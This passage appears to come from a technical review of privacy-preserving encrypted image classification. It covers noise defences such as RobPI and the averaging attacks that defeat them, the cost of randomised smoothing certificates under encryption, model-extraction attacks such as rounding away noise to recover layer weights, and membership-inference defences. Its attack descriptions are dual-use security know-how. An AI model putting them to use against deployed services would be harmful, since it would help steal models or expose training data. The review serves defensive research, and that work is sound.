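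On an encrypted service, attackers can choose their own limit on the total change to an image, unless a person will see the image later. PI-Attack as published limits only the number of queries, not the total change. Xue and colleagues used the same step schedule against the defended networks as against the undefended ones, so their results don't show what an attacker could achieve with steps chosen to overcome the noise.

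### RobPI against repeated queries

Xue and colleagues did test averaging. They attacked the version of RobPI with noise training and sent each image one to five times, while keeping the total number of queries about the same. The failure rates were:

| Answers per image | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | Retinopathy, untargeted | Retinopathy, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.36% | 91.88% | 66.41% | 88.67% |
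| 2 | 62.19% | 86.99% | 58.53% | 71.85% |
| 3 | 59.08% | 83.52% | 60.88% | 79.01% |
| 4 | 54.76% | 87.31% | 69.09% | 85.96% |
| 5 | 61.93% | 91.98% | 71.67% | 89.44% |

Repeating each query a few times helps the attacker in every column. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, three repeats double the attacker's success rate, from 8.12% to 16.48%. On the retinal photographs, two repeats raise the rate from 11.33% to 28.15%, although the attacker has only about 50 queries in total. An attacker would choose the best number of repeats, so 83.52% is a better measure of the defence's success rate on CIFAR-10 than the 91.88% that Xue and colleagues use as their headline figure.

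The failure rates rise again with more repeats because the attacker runs out of queries. As Xue and colleagues explain, 300 queries allow 300 comparisons without repeats, but only 60 if each is repeated five times. PI-Attack used about 200 queries per image in targeted attacks on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, so an attacker limited to 60 comparisons would probably often fail even without the defense.

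Allowing more queries would remove this handicap. With 1,500 queries and five repeats, the attacker could again make 300 comparisons, and the chance of misreading a change of 0.1 would be 5.7% instead of 24%. The failure rate should then drop well below 83.52%, though only a test could show how far.

### Two countermeasures

Xue and colleagues propose two ways to stop attackers from averaging out the noise. One is to draw the noise from a distribution with a mean of 3 instead of zero, so that the average no longer converges to the true score. They report that this raised the targeted failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 83.52% to 90.74% (90.47% in their text) and the untargeted rate from 54.76% to 64.19%. Clean accuracy hardly changed, at 74.53%.

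This shouldn't work. If the server adds 3 to the cat score in every answer, the attacker who subtracts one answer from another gets

(*f*₂ + 3) − (*f*₁ + 3) = *f*₂ − *f*₁.

The shift cancels between queries, before any averaging. It also can't protect the gap between two classes in a single answer, because it raises both scores by 3. A different shift for each class would change the gap, but shifts of that size would change many labels, which the accuracy figure rules out. Each class's shift would also still cancel between queries.

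Something else must therefore explain the improvement. It ranges from 6 to 15 points across all four settings, so chance seems unlikely. The size of the noise or the way the attack ran may have differed between the two tests, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell. Until someone can explain the result, a defender shouldn't rely on the shift.

The other countermeasure is to add the noise in the penultimate layer. On CIFAR-10, this lowers clean accuracy by almost four points and raises the targeted failure rate by about two. The tradeoff is better on the retinal photographs, where the targeted failure rate rises from 71.85% to 77.30% and accuracy falls from 68.09% to 66.89%.

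This noise still averages out, because it has a mean of zero and each query gets a fresh draw. If only a weighted sum follows that layer, as the paper's description suggests, the noise at the scores shrinks with √*N* as before. More noise reaching the scores is the simplest explanation for both the gain and the lost accuracy. Xue and colleagues could have checked this by raising σ on the scores until accuracy fell by the same amount.

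### Why encryption makes repeats hard to stop

Defenders of unencrypted models can counter averaging better by giving the same image the same noise every time. *ADS-C* (2026), a defence against model copying, calculates its changes to the scores from the input, so repeated queries return identical answers. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) avoids fresh randomness for the same reason. A random version of that defence would give one of two answers to each query, one of which reveals the right direction for the attack. The attacker could repeat the query until both answers appeared. The paper gives an average of five queries when the two answers are equally likely, although the usual calculation gives three.

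An encrypted service can't easily copy this approach. Encrypting the same image again produces a different ciphertext, so a server that derived its noise from the ciphertext would produce new noise each time. Reusing one noise value for everything an account sends would be worse, because the noise would cancel when the client compared two answers.

The server could try to calculate the noise from the encrypted pixels. To mislead an attacker, the noise must differ between two almost identical images, and a function that does this needs many multiplications in a row. A simple polynomial would be feasible, but it would give neighbouring images nearly the same noise, which would again cancel. Encryption without randomness would let the server detect repeated queries, but it would also let the server encrypt a guess at the client's image and check whether it matched.

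Dashtbani and colleagues point out that heavy averaging makes an attack easier to notice, but a server that can't read the queries can detect only that an account is sending many of them.

### Slow queries as a partial brake

The server can still limit or charge for queries, and encrypted queries are slow. One photograph took 7.43 minutes in the test by Baruch and colleagues described earlier, so repeating a single image 330 times would take 41 hours. But an attacker whose patterns change the score by 0.1 needs only four repeats per comparison. An attack with 200 comparisons would then take about four days, which a determined attacker might accept. Using several accounts in parallel would shorten the attack.

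Packing many images into one ciphertext can let a client remove most or all of the noise in a single run. The BFV settings in the RobPI paper allow 16,384 numbers in each ciphertext. Some services might use that space to process many images at once, and a client could fill the whole batch with copies of one image. If the server drew separate noise for each copy, the client could average 16,384 answers from one run, which would reduce noise of 0.1 to about 0.0008. If the server added the same noise to every image in the batch, the client could include both the original and the altered image and subtract one output from the other, which would cancel the noise exactly. A service that fills each ciphertext with the pixels of one image avoids this problem but processes fewer images at once.

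### Attacks that use only labels

An attacker can also ignore the scores and use a label-only attack, which typically relies on a binary search to find where the label changes. These attacks usually need thousands of queries, according to Dashtbani and colleagues, while the best score-based attacks can succeed with dozens.

Noise makes this search unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues found that an undefended ResNet-50 kept 20.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the SignFlip attack, compared with 85.5% with input noise and 82.5% with noise in the hidden layers. They also found that RayS, which searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest, was more effective than the score-based attacks, even against defended models. These results suggest that the effect of noise depends heavily on the attack.

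Xue and colleagues have not published a test of either attack against RobPI, but the formula for score noise gives a rough estimate of the results. At a score margin of 0.05 and σ = 0.1, the noise swaps the top two classes 36% of the time. An attacker who sends the image eleven times and takes the majority label gets it wrong 17% of the time. Averaging the eleven scores would reduce the error to 12%, so an attacker who receives scores has little reason to use only the labels.

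The attacker can also accept an image slightly further from the original than necessary, where the wrong class leads by 0.5 and noise of 0.1 hardly ever changes the label.

### Images prepared on another model

Noise on the scores gives even less protection against transfer attacks, because the attacker searches for adversarial images on a substitute model. The attacker then needs only one query per image to test whether it works on the real model.

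The main papers on noise defences leave out transfer attacks, which are built on a substitute model. Qin and colleagues reason that a substitute usually needs the same training data as the target, which is hard to get. Nguyen and colleagues note that success varies with how the substitute and target were trained, and leave the subject to future work. Xue and colleagues run no transfer tests. Qin and colleagues' argument is weaker for a service that answers queries, because the client can train a substitute on the answers.

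A substitute model can help even when its adversarial images don't transfer. In an image with 3,072 pixel values, a random direction typically changes the score only about 1/55 as much as the steepest direction does. If a direction taken from the substitute has a fifth of the steepest direction's effect, it changes the score about 11 times as much as a random direction. One comparison along it is then as reliable as about 120 repeats along a random direction. PI-Attack would probably gain less, because it starts with low frequencies, which already work better than random directions.

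### Testing a randomised defence

These results show why the choice of attacker matters so much in tests of a noise defence. Qin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence, and in their main comparison they use the step size and number of repeats that work best for each attack. Nguyen and colleagues report results for both a fixed budget and one that grows with the number of repeats, and they exclude successes due to one lucky draw of noise.

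The RobPI tests meet only part of this standard, because Xue and colleagues vary the number of repeats but keep the query budget fixed and don't adjust the step size. A stronger test would let an attacker using PI-Attack choose the number of repeats and the step size, allow 300 queries for each repeat, and send the final image many times to see whether it reliably gets the wrong label.

Defences that don't use randomness also need careful testing. One such defence, AAA, changes the scores in a fixed way, so that the attacker's measure of progress rises and falls like a sine wave and the search gets stuck in a dip. Pendulum, an attack by Dashtbani and colleagues, reverses direction whenever it has made no progress for several steps. On ResNet-18, it raised Square's success rate against AAA from 45.80% to 81.42%, though successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average instead of 115.

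Javeri and colleagues therefore tested their fixed defence, Gradient Confusion, against averaging and Pendulum, and reported the worse result as the measure of its strength. On a ViT trained on ImageNet, Square succeeded on 24.04% of images with averaging and 30.12% with Pendulum. But the ordinary Square attack had succeeded on 33.83% in their main test, so the worst case has to include the attack without any adaptation. Averaging wastes queries against a fixed defence, because repeating a query returns the same answer.

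## Certified robustness by randomised smoothing, and its cost under encryption

The evidence for the noise defences discussed so far depends on which attacks researchers tried, whereas randomised smoothing comes with a proof. The defender classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority vote. The proof guarantees that no change to the image below a certain size can alter the outcome, even if the attacker knows the model's weights.

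Randomised smoothing uses the same kind of noise as RND, an independent Gaussian value added to every pixel. But RND classifies one noisy copy per query, while smoothing needs hundreds or thousands. A server can process these copies in seconds if they are unencrypted, but the same work can take days on ciphertexts.

### A certificate from differential privacy

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, gave the first certificate of this kind that worked for large networks. Their method, PixelDP, borrows from differential privacy, which adds noise to statistics about a database so that the output reveals little about any one record. A randomised computation *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases *d* and *d*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of outputs,

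P(*A*(*d*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε P(*A*(*d*′) ∈ *S*) + δ.

With small ε and δ, changing one record hardly changes the probability of any output. Lecuyer and colleagues treat the image as the database and its pixels as the records, and measure the difference between two images by the ℓ2 norm. They add enough noise for the inequality to hold for any two images up to a distance *L* apart. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the average scores then obey the same inequality, and no change of size *L* can alter the label as long as

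average top score > e^(2ε) × average runner-up score + (1 + e^ε)δ.

The factor e^ε enters twice because the attacker's change could both lower the top score and raise its rival.

The noise can be added to the pixels or inside the network, where its size has to grow with the sensitivity of the layers before it, meaning the most their output can change per unit of change in the image. This sensitivity is easy to calculate for the first layer, but the bounds get looser with each layer after that, so Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding the noise early. Certifying robustness with noise on the scores would need a useful bound on the sensitivity of the whole network. RobPI doesn't provide one, so its score noise carries no certificate.

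PixelDP certified 60% of test images in both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. It lowered ordinary accuracy by about nine percentage points.

### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced the privacy argument with a direct one and obtained a much larger guarantee from the same noise. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel. Let *p*A be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the most likely class, and *p*B the probability for the runner-up. No change with an ℓ2 norm below

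*r* = (*s*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

can alter the majority vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If *s* is 0.25 and the network classifies 90% of the noisy copies as a cat and 10% as a dog, the certified radius is 0.32. Applied to the same votes, PixelDP's condition certifies a radius of only about 0.10.

The proof looks for the network that would be easiest to fool. Suppose there are two classes, and all anyone knows is that the network classifies 90% of the noisy copies as a cat. The attacker shifts the image by some amount in some direction, and the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The shift does the most damage if the boundary between cat and dog is flat and at right angles to it. To leave 90% of the cloud on the cat side, that boundary must lie 1.28*s* from the original image. After a shift of length *D*,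 the share of cat votes is therefore at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *D*/*s*).

At *D* = 0.2 this share is 68%, so "cat" is still the majority answer. The share falls to 50% at *D* = 0.32, which is the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues also prove that certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about the network than *p*A and *p*B.

The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to networks with ReLUs, square activations or 8-bit weights. It also covers averaging attacks, because an attacker who averages many answers to defeat RND learns the network's average behaviour around the image, which the certificate already describes.

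The network must classify noisy images well, or *p*A will be too low. Cohen and colleagues therefore train it on images with the same level of noise, and Lecuyer and colleagues got almost no certified accuracy when they trained without noise. The server can do this training on unencrypted data before the service opens. Xue and colleagues already train with noise levels up to 0.25, so their network might be a reasonable candidate for smoothing, but they don't report how it classifies heavily noised images.

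### Small radii and large attacks

A radius of 0.32 is small. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, it allows an attacker to change one value by 82 brightness levels out of 255, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.5 levels each. In Xue and colleagues' tests on undefended networks, PI-Attack changed CIFAR-10 images by an average of 3.61 in untargeted attacks and 4.87 in targeted ones. If those tests used the same scale, these changes are 11 and 15 times the radius, or about 17 and 22 levels on every pixel value.

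The scale of these averages is not stated, however. Many programs rescale CIFAR-10 images so that the pixel values have a standard deviation of about 1, which makes every distance about four times larger. If the averages were measured on rescaled images, they correspond to roughly 0.9 and 1.2 before rescaling, still three to four times the radius. PI-Attack also does nothing to keep its changes small, so smaller ones might have fooled the same networks.

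More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. With 90% of the votes, certifying a change of 3.61 takes noise of *s* = 2.8, nearly three times the full range of a pixel. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified these shares of the photographs:

| Noise, *s* | Correct without an attack | Certified radius | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
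| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

CIFAR-10 images would probably do worse at the same noise level, because larger images stay recognisable under more noise. RND's noise is far too weak to certify a large radius. Even if the network classified 99% of the noisy copies correctly at a noise level of 0.02, the certified radius would be only 0.047.

So if PI-Attack's changes are between 3.6 and 4.9 in size, smoothing could rule out very few of them. The certificate is more useful if a person also looks at the image, as in the insurance example, because the attacker then has to keep the changes small.

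### Who adds the noise and who counts the votes

In the simplest arrangement under encryption, the client sends one encrypted image. The server makes many copies of it, adds fresh noise to every pixel of each copy and runs the network on all of them.

The server then has a set of ten encrypted scores for each copy. To turn each set into a vote, it has to find the highest score, which requires the comparisons that BFV and CKKS handle badly. Adding up the votes is easy, but checking whether one class has won by a safe margin takes another comparison.

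*Private and Reliable Neural Network Inference* (Jovanović, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) describes Phoenix, a system that runs randomised smoothing under homomorphic encryption. Jovanović and colleagues identify finding the highest score as a key challenge, since simple workarounds are far too slow. They approximate this and similar functions in a form that runs on ciphertexts, and report that Phoenix works "without incurring prohibitive latencies". The example in their published code certifies handwritten digits, which need a much smaller network than photographs, so it gives little indication of the running time for a network like ResNet-20.

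When two scores are almost equal, an approximate comparison can return a value between "yes" and "no", so the noisy copy contributes a fraction of a vote to each class. A sound certificate has to allow for this error.

Averaging the scores, as PixelDP does, avoids the vote, because the server only has to add the encrypted scores of all the copies. But PixelDP's proof requires scores between 0 and 1, which normally means applying softmax, and softmax, like the vote, is hard to compute on ciphertexts.

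The server could instead return all the scores and let the client count the votes. This needs no comparisons on ciphertexts, but with 1,000 copies the client receives 1,000 sets of scores for every image. Averaging them reduces the random error by a factor of about 32, so an attacker can measure progress precisely while searching for a change larger than the certified radius. The certificate still holds within that radius, because it covers attackers who know everything about the model.

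Vote totals also help the attacker. If the number of cat votes drops from 900 to 850 out of 1,000, the client can be fairly sure that its last pattern worked. To prevent this, the server would have to run the whole test on ciphertexts and return only the winning class, or no class if the vote was too close.

An honest client doesn't have this problem. In the insurance example, the insurer holds the key and the dishonest customer supplies the photograph. The insurer can make noisy copies of the photograph, encrypt them, send them as ordinary queries and count the decrypted answers. The provider must train the model on noisy images, but the service can otherwise stay as it is. The customer could still practise attacks through their own account, but could not change the outcome of the vote with an alteration smaller than the certified radius.

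### How many copies, and how long they take

Nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues' method first classifies 100 copies to guess the winning class. It then classifies many more, calculates a lower confidence limit for *p*A, and assumes that the runner-up gets all the remaining votes. In their experiments, they used 100,000 copies and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network took 15 seconds on one graphics processor.

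Encrypted inference is much slower than unencrypted inference. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* reports an average of 8.86 seconds per image for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, using a 32-core processor. It processes images in batches of 512, and each batch takes 76 minutes and 99 GB of memory. On 1,024 test images, the encrypted network was 92.2% accurate, compared with 92.8% for the original. *HyPHEN* (2023) reports 1.40 seconds per encrypted image for the same network and dataset on a graphics processor.

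The next table combines these running times with the certified radius at *s* = 0.25, again allowing a 0.1% chance of error. It leaves out the 100 copies for the initial guess and the time to count votes.

| Copies | Radius if 90% agree | Radius if all agree | Time at the 2026 speed | Time at HyPHEN's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 24 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 2.5 hours | 23 minutes |
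| 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 25 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 10 days | 39 hours |

(The 24 minutes are for a batch of 128, which is less efficient, at 11.43 seconds per image.)

When 90% of an image's copies agree, using 100,000 copies instead of 1,000 takes a hundred times as long and enlarges the radius by only 0.04. The larger number is worthwhile only if nearly all the copies agree. Even then, the sample size limits the radius, because if every sampled copy agrees, a copy outside the sample could still be classified differently.

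The copies don't depend on one another, so a provider could divide them among many machines. Even so, a hundred servers would need about two and a half hours to process 100,000 copies of a single image. Xue and colleagues (2022) object to this kind of overhead in another defence that combines the answers to several noisy copies. They cite Cohen and colleagues but don't test smoothing.

A service can avoid most of this work by certifying in advance. The provider runs the adapted network on labelled test images without encryption, which should give nearly the same results. It can then state, for example, that the smoothed model classifies half of such images correctly and that no change below 0.5 would alter those answers. For each real query, the server only has to find the winning class, which takes far fewer copies. On unencrypted ImageNet photographs at *s* = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues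 reached 65% accuracy with 100 copies. Their method gave no answer for 12% of the images because the vote was too close, compared with 4% at 1,000 copies and 1% at 10,000.

With 100 copies, an encrypted query would take 24 minutes at the 2026 speed. That might be acceptable for an insurance claim, but the client would get a label without a certified radius for its image.

### Why noisy copies suit batches

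Encrypted inference is fastest in large batches, but a single client rarely has 512 images to classify at once, and the server can't normally combine ciphertexts from clients with different keys. Smoothing can fill a batch from a single image, because it classifies many noisy copies of that image.

The packing method in *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* also suits randomised smoothing. It packs up to 32 CIFAR-10 images into three ciphertexts, one per colour channel. The client could fill all 32 places with copies of its one image. The server would then add different noise to each place with one addition per ciphertext, and could repeat this 16 times on the same three ciphertexts to get 512 different noisy copies. The client would upload 3 ciphertexts instead of 48.

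The server can process the votes together in the same way. Ten scores for each of 512 copies make 5,120 numbers, and one ciphertext has room for 32,768, so the server can look for each copy's highest score at the same time. The network already approximates ReLU, which also depends on a comparison, after most of its layers, so evaluating the copies would probably take more time than counting the votes.

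Packing does add a risk that one extreme copy could spoil the others in the same ciphertext. Smoothing noise pushes many pixel values below 0 or above 1, which makes the CKKS overflows described earlier more likely. Manino, who co-wrote the paper on those overflows, notes in a set of slides that they corrupt the ciphertext. The designer therefore has to choose the ranges for noisy images, not clean ones.

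### What can void a certificate

The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier that exploits the rounding. It checks whether subtracting 210/255 from a number *x* and adding it back returns exactly *x*, which is always true in exact arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic, noisy copies of 210/255 always pass, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 do. Smoothing therefore certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, even though the smoothed classifier assigns 0, only 0.82 away, to the other class.

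Voráček and Hein extended the trick to images. One of their classifiers received certificates with a radius of 3 for all of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images they used, although each image had an adversarial version within a distance of 1. They had designed this classifier to receive false certificates, and they found no substantial errors in the certificates of ordinary classifiers. But they warn that a dishonest company could use such a model to pass a safety test. A client of an encrypted service would find this hard to detect, because it never sees the model. They also give a corrected procedure for images that takes almost no extra time.

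Encrypted integers should avoid this problem, because fixed-point addition doesn't round and the result doesn't reveal which image the noise was added to. But rounded noise is not exactly Gaussian. Voráček and Hein point out that an existing version of smoothing for integer arithmetic takes its formula from the continuous Gaussian distribution, so its certificates are only approximate.

Certificates can also be wrong because they rely on sampling. At a 0.1% failure rate, up to one certificate in a thousand could be false. An attacker who can submit the same image 1,000 times could have up to a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate. The provider can lower the failure rate with only a small reduction in the certified radius, but must account for repeated attempts when setting it.

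An attacker can also try to stop the method from answering. Cohen and colleagues note that a change slightly smaller than the radius can bring the vote so close to a tie that the method usually declines to answer. The certificate rules out a wrong winner, but it does not guarantee an answer.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object more broadly that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. A certificate gives the distance within which the label stays the same, but doesn't show that the label is correct. An adversarial image can also have a certificate. In their extreme example, a classifier gives every image the same class with a probability of 0.75, so all its answers are certified and most are wrong.

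The certificate still works if the attacker's change is smaller than the certified radius, as Cullen and colleagues accept. Suppose the service receives a photograph with a certified radius of 0.32, and the attacker could have changed it by no more than 0.2. The original photograph must then have had the same label. An encrypted service can't check the size of the change, because it sees neither the original nor the altered image. The ℓ2 guarantee also gives little protection against rotating or shifting an image, which can change many pixels by large amounts.

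Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers, because a certified radius shows them where not to search. They recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Encrypted inference makes that difficult, because only the client can decrypt the certificate for its own image. A server that doesn't trust its clients could return the winning label without the radius, but that would also hide the size of the guarantee from honest clients, such as the insurer. *Robust Privacy* (2026), however, relies on the same kind of radius to protect the privacy of inputs.

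## What noise does for the privacy of data and model

An encrypted service involves three secrets: the client's input, the server's model and the data used to train that model. Encryption hides the input, even when the server adds noise to the ciphertexts. The other two secrets can leak through the answers, which the client decrypts. With enough accurate answers, a client may be able to copy the model or find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

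The provider therefore has to balance the privacy of clients' inputs, the accuracy of its answers and the protection of its model. Hiding the inputs stops it from spotting a client who is copying the model, and exact answers give that client the most information. Adding noise reduces what the client learns, but it also makes answers worse for honest clients. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) makes the same point about unencrypted models, where noise against copying must be carefully calibrated to keep the service useful for its intended users.

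### Copying a model through its answers

Most designs for encrypted inference don't try to prevent someone from copying the model using its final answers. Biswas, Chartier and colleagues compare several families of designs in *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) and note that all of them treat such copying as out of scope.

Chaturvedi and colleagues showed how such an attack might work on their Concrete ML digit classifier, which returns only labels. The client starts with 1,000 labelled digits, slightly brightens the pixels of each, sends the altered images to the service and records the labels. It then trains its own network on the original and altered images. With 4,000 queries, the copy reached an accuracy of 88% or 89% (the paper gives both figures). The original classifier, trained on 50,000 images, reached 96%. The abstract reports 5,000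 queries and a 7% loss of accuracy, but 1,000 of the 5,000 are the images the client already had.

It isn't clear how much the client learned from the service. Brightening a 7 slightly doesn't change its label, so the service mostly returned labels that the client already knew. A small network trained on 1,000 digits alone can often classify well over 80% of new ones, and Chaturvedi and colleagues don't report how well their network did without the queries. They also measured the copy's accuracy on the original model's training set and the original's accuracy on the test set.

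They then repeated the attack on a model defended by adversarial training, and the copy did no worse, reaching 89% with 3,000 queries. When the defender instead labelled the altered training images with the original model's predictions, the copy reached 90% with 8,000 queries. This is unsurprising, since adversarial training makes a model's answers more reliable, which helps anyone learning from them.

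Clients can copy a model with far fewer queries if they receive scores instead of only labels. *HE-OFT* (2026) describes a service in which the client computes 768 features from its input and the server applies one secret linear layer to them. If the server returned scores, the client could recover the layer exactly from 769 queries by solving linear equations. With labels alone, the client would need between 12,000 and 200,000 queries.

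Score noise would do little to protect such a layer. A client who wants to learn one weight can set the matching feature to 1 and the rest to zero, then compare the score with the score for all zeros. Noise of σ = 0.1 makes the result less exact, but the client can send 1,000 instead of 1, which makes the weight's effect on the score a thousand times larger and leaves the noise unchanged. The server can't check the size of an encrypted feature, so only the number range of the encryption scheme limits how large a value the client can send. Deeper networks aren't linear, but a client can train a copy of one on its noisy scores. Training averages over many examples, which reduces the effect of noise with a mean of zero.

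Wrong labels don't stop copying either. *HE-OFT* cites a result for a server that answers incorrectly with a constant probability *w* below one half. Copying then takes at most 8/(1 − 2*w*)² times as much effort, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. The fraction is 12.5 at *w* = 0.1 and 200 at *w* = 0.4, but few honest clients would pay for a service that is wrong 40% of the time.

Several other defences against copying also need the plaintext query. According to *HE-OFT*, these include giving misleading answers to unusual queries, making suspicious clients do extra computation, and marking the answers with a secret pattern that would show up in a copy. Owners can still test a suspected copy after the theft. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe methods in which the owner prepares inputs close to the original model's class boundaries and checks whether the suspected copy gives them the same labels.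 A thief who runs the copy as an encrypted service can't recognise these test queries.

### Shuffled layers and noise that rounding removes

Some services give the client far more than final scores. In SAFHIRE, Biswas and colleagues' system, the server computes each linear layer on ciphertexts and sends the result to the client. The client decrypts it, applies ReLU exactly, re-encrypts the result and sends it back for the next layer. This avoids bootstrapping, which took 63% to 82% of the running time in the fully encrypted system the researchers measured. Inference was up to 7.6 times faster with SAFHIRE.

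It also shows the client the output of every layer. The client could otherwise recover all the weights of a layer with *d* inputs in *d* + 1 queries, by the same method as for the linear layer above, so SAFHIRE shuffles the outputs of each layer except the last into a secret order before sending them. The client can still apply ReLU, which acts on each number separately, and the server restores the order in the next round. Biswas and colleagues argue that nobody could guess the order of 512 outputs, and that shuffling combined with the noise in the ciphertexts can provide differential privacy.

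Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, broke this protection. With 8-bit precision, every correct output is a multiple of 1/256, and decryption works only if the ciphertext noise stays below half a step, or 1/512. The client can therefore remove all the noise by rounding to the nearest multiple. For example, 0.2510 becomes 64/256. The client then sorts the numbers to obtain an exact list of the values in each column of weights (with the layer's biases added, if it has any). Because of the sorting, drawing a new order for every query made no difference. Kim and Lee recovered these lists for all 21 linear layers of a ResNet-20 from 5,712 queries, without error.

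The same argument refutes the claim of differential privacy. If two inputs produce outputs that differ by at least one step, the noisy versions of those outputs never overlap, so an observer can always tell them apart. The guarantee from Biswas and colleagues holds if each layer's output is already differentially private before shuffling, but Kim and Lee prove that it can't be while decryption remains reliable. They add that this kind of privacy wouldn't hide the model anyway, because it limits how well an observer can distinguish two inputs to one model, whereas hiding a model means preventing an observer from distinguishing two models.

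The attack doesn't recover the position of each weight within its column, so the client can't simply run the stolen network. But the lists identify the model. Kim and Lee used them to tell apart all 20 of their separately trained networks and to match 15 fine-tuned networks to the right parents. They also report that the lists improve a copy trained on the model's scores by up to 3.1 percentage points. This result is weaker than it sounds, because statistics from an unrelated network helped almost as much (74.02% accuracy against 74.66%).

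Biswas and colleagues suggest that the server could add more noise, but they leave the loss of accuracy to future work. Kim and Lee measured this loss by adding noise after every convolutional layer. They give the size of the noise as a multiple *m* of half a step, so at 8 bits, *m* = 100 allows noise of up to about 0.2. Elsewhere in their paper, *m* is the number of outputs of a layer.

| Noise multiple *m* | Largest noise value | ResNet-20 models identified | ResNet-20 accuracy | ResNet-56 accuracy |
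|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 20 of 20 | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1 of 20 | 59.0% | 48.9% |
| 5,000 | 9.8 | 1 of 20 | 10.1% | 10.0% |

These figures are for Gaussian noise cut off at the maximum. Uniform noise with the same maximum reduced accuracy more, to 18.7% and 12.5% at *m* = 1,000. A larger network, ResNet-50, lost its accuracy between *m* = 30 and *m* = 70, since noise builds up across its 53 layers.

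Kim and Lee conclude that no amount of noise stops the attack while keeping the service useful. Their results support this for identifying a model, but noise is a substantial obstacle to recovering its exact weights. At *m* = 100, the recovered values were off by 0.11 on average, or about 28 steps, while accuracy was unchanged. To average this error down to less than half a step, the client would have to repeat each query about 3,000 times, which comes to more than 10 million queries for the whole network.

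RPNet and RobPI avoid this attack because they send the client only the final scores. Xue and colleagues mention resistance to layer-by-layer copying as an advantage of non-interactive encryption. Rounding doesn't remove the noise in their scores, because the noise spans a huge number of steps in the fixed-point encoding.

### Finding out who was in the training data

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a model's training data included a particular record. If a hospital trained a model on patients with brain tumours, someone who identifies a patient's scan as a training image learns the diagnosis. These attacks work because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. The attacker needs only the model's answers, so encrypting the queries doesn't prevent the attack.

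Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIGuard*, first tested whether the errors from approximations used in encrypted inference are enough to protect the training data. They attacked models with four approximate versions of softmax. The two most accurate versions leaked about as much as exact softmax did. One of the less accurate versions leaked much more on CIFAR-10, where the most successful attack was right 86.56% of the time, compared with 60.48% for exact softmax. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, because half of the test records were training records. Approximation errors are therefore no substitute for noise designed to protect the data.

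The SIGuard defence calculates noise for each prediction. The model owner trains a small network to imitate an attacker, and SIGuard searches for the smallest change to the scores that makes this network's output wrong without changing which class scores highest. The model's accuracy doesn't change, but its confidence values become less trustworthy.

SIGuard runs the search on hidden data, using secret sharing among three servers instead of homomorphic encryption. Each server holds random-looking pieces of every number, and the method is safe as long as no two servers combine their pieces. The servers exchange messages to carry out comparisons, softmax and the other steps that BFV and CKKS handle badly. This added about 1.1 seconds to each CIFAR-10 prediction on a fast local network and took 126 seconds over a simulated long-distance connection.

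The number of search steps could reveal whether a record was in the training data. In one data set, records that needed more than 160 steps were never training records, and a dishonest server could count the steps and tell a client. Wang and colleagues therefore always run the same number of steps.

The next table shows how often three attacks were right with and without SIGuard. The shadow-model attack trains a network to recognise members, the threshold attack looks for high confidence, and the likelihood-ratio attack uses a statistical test. CH-MNIST contains images of tissue, Location30 contains records of places people visited, and Texas100 contains hospital records.

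| Data | Shadow-model attack | Threshold attack | Likelihood-ratio attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.60% to 50.30% | 58.35% to 57.35% | 61.95% to 44.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.85% to 54.45% | 73.00% to 67.10% | 82.55% to 67.20% |
| CH-MNIST | 76.95% to 50.90% | 72.10% to 54.45% | 69.60% to 61.55% |
| Location30 | 98.93% to 51.86% | 92.40% to 50.00% | 71.73% to 71.00% |
| Texas100 | 78.00% to 53.90% | 75.85% to 58.40% | 72.70% to 72.55% |

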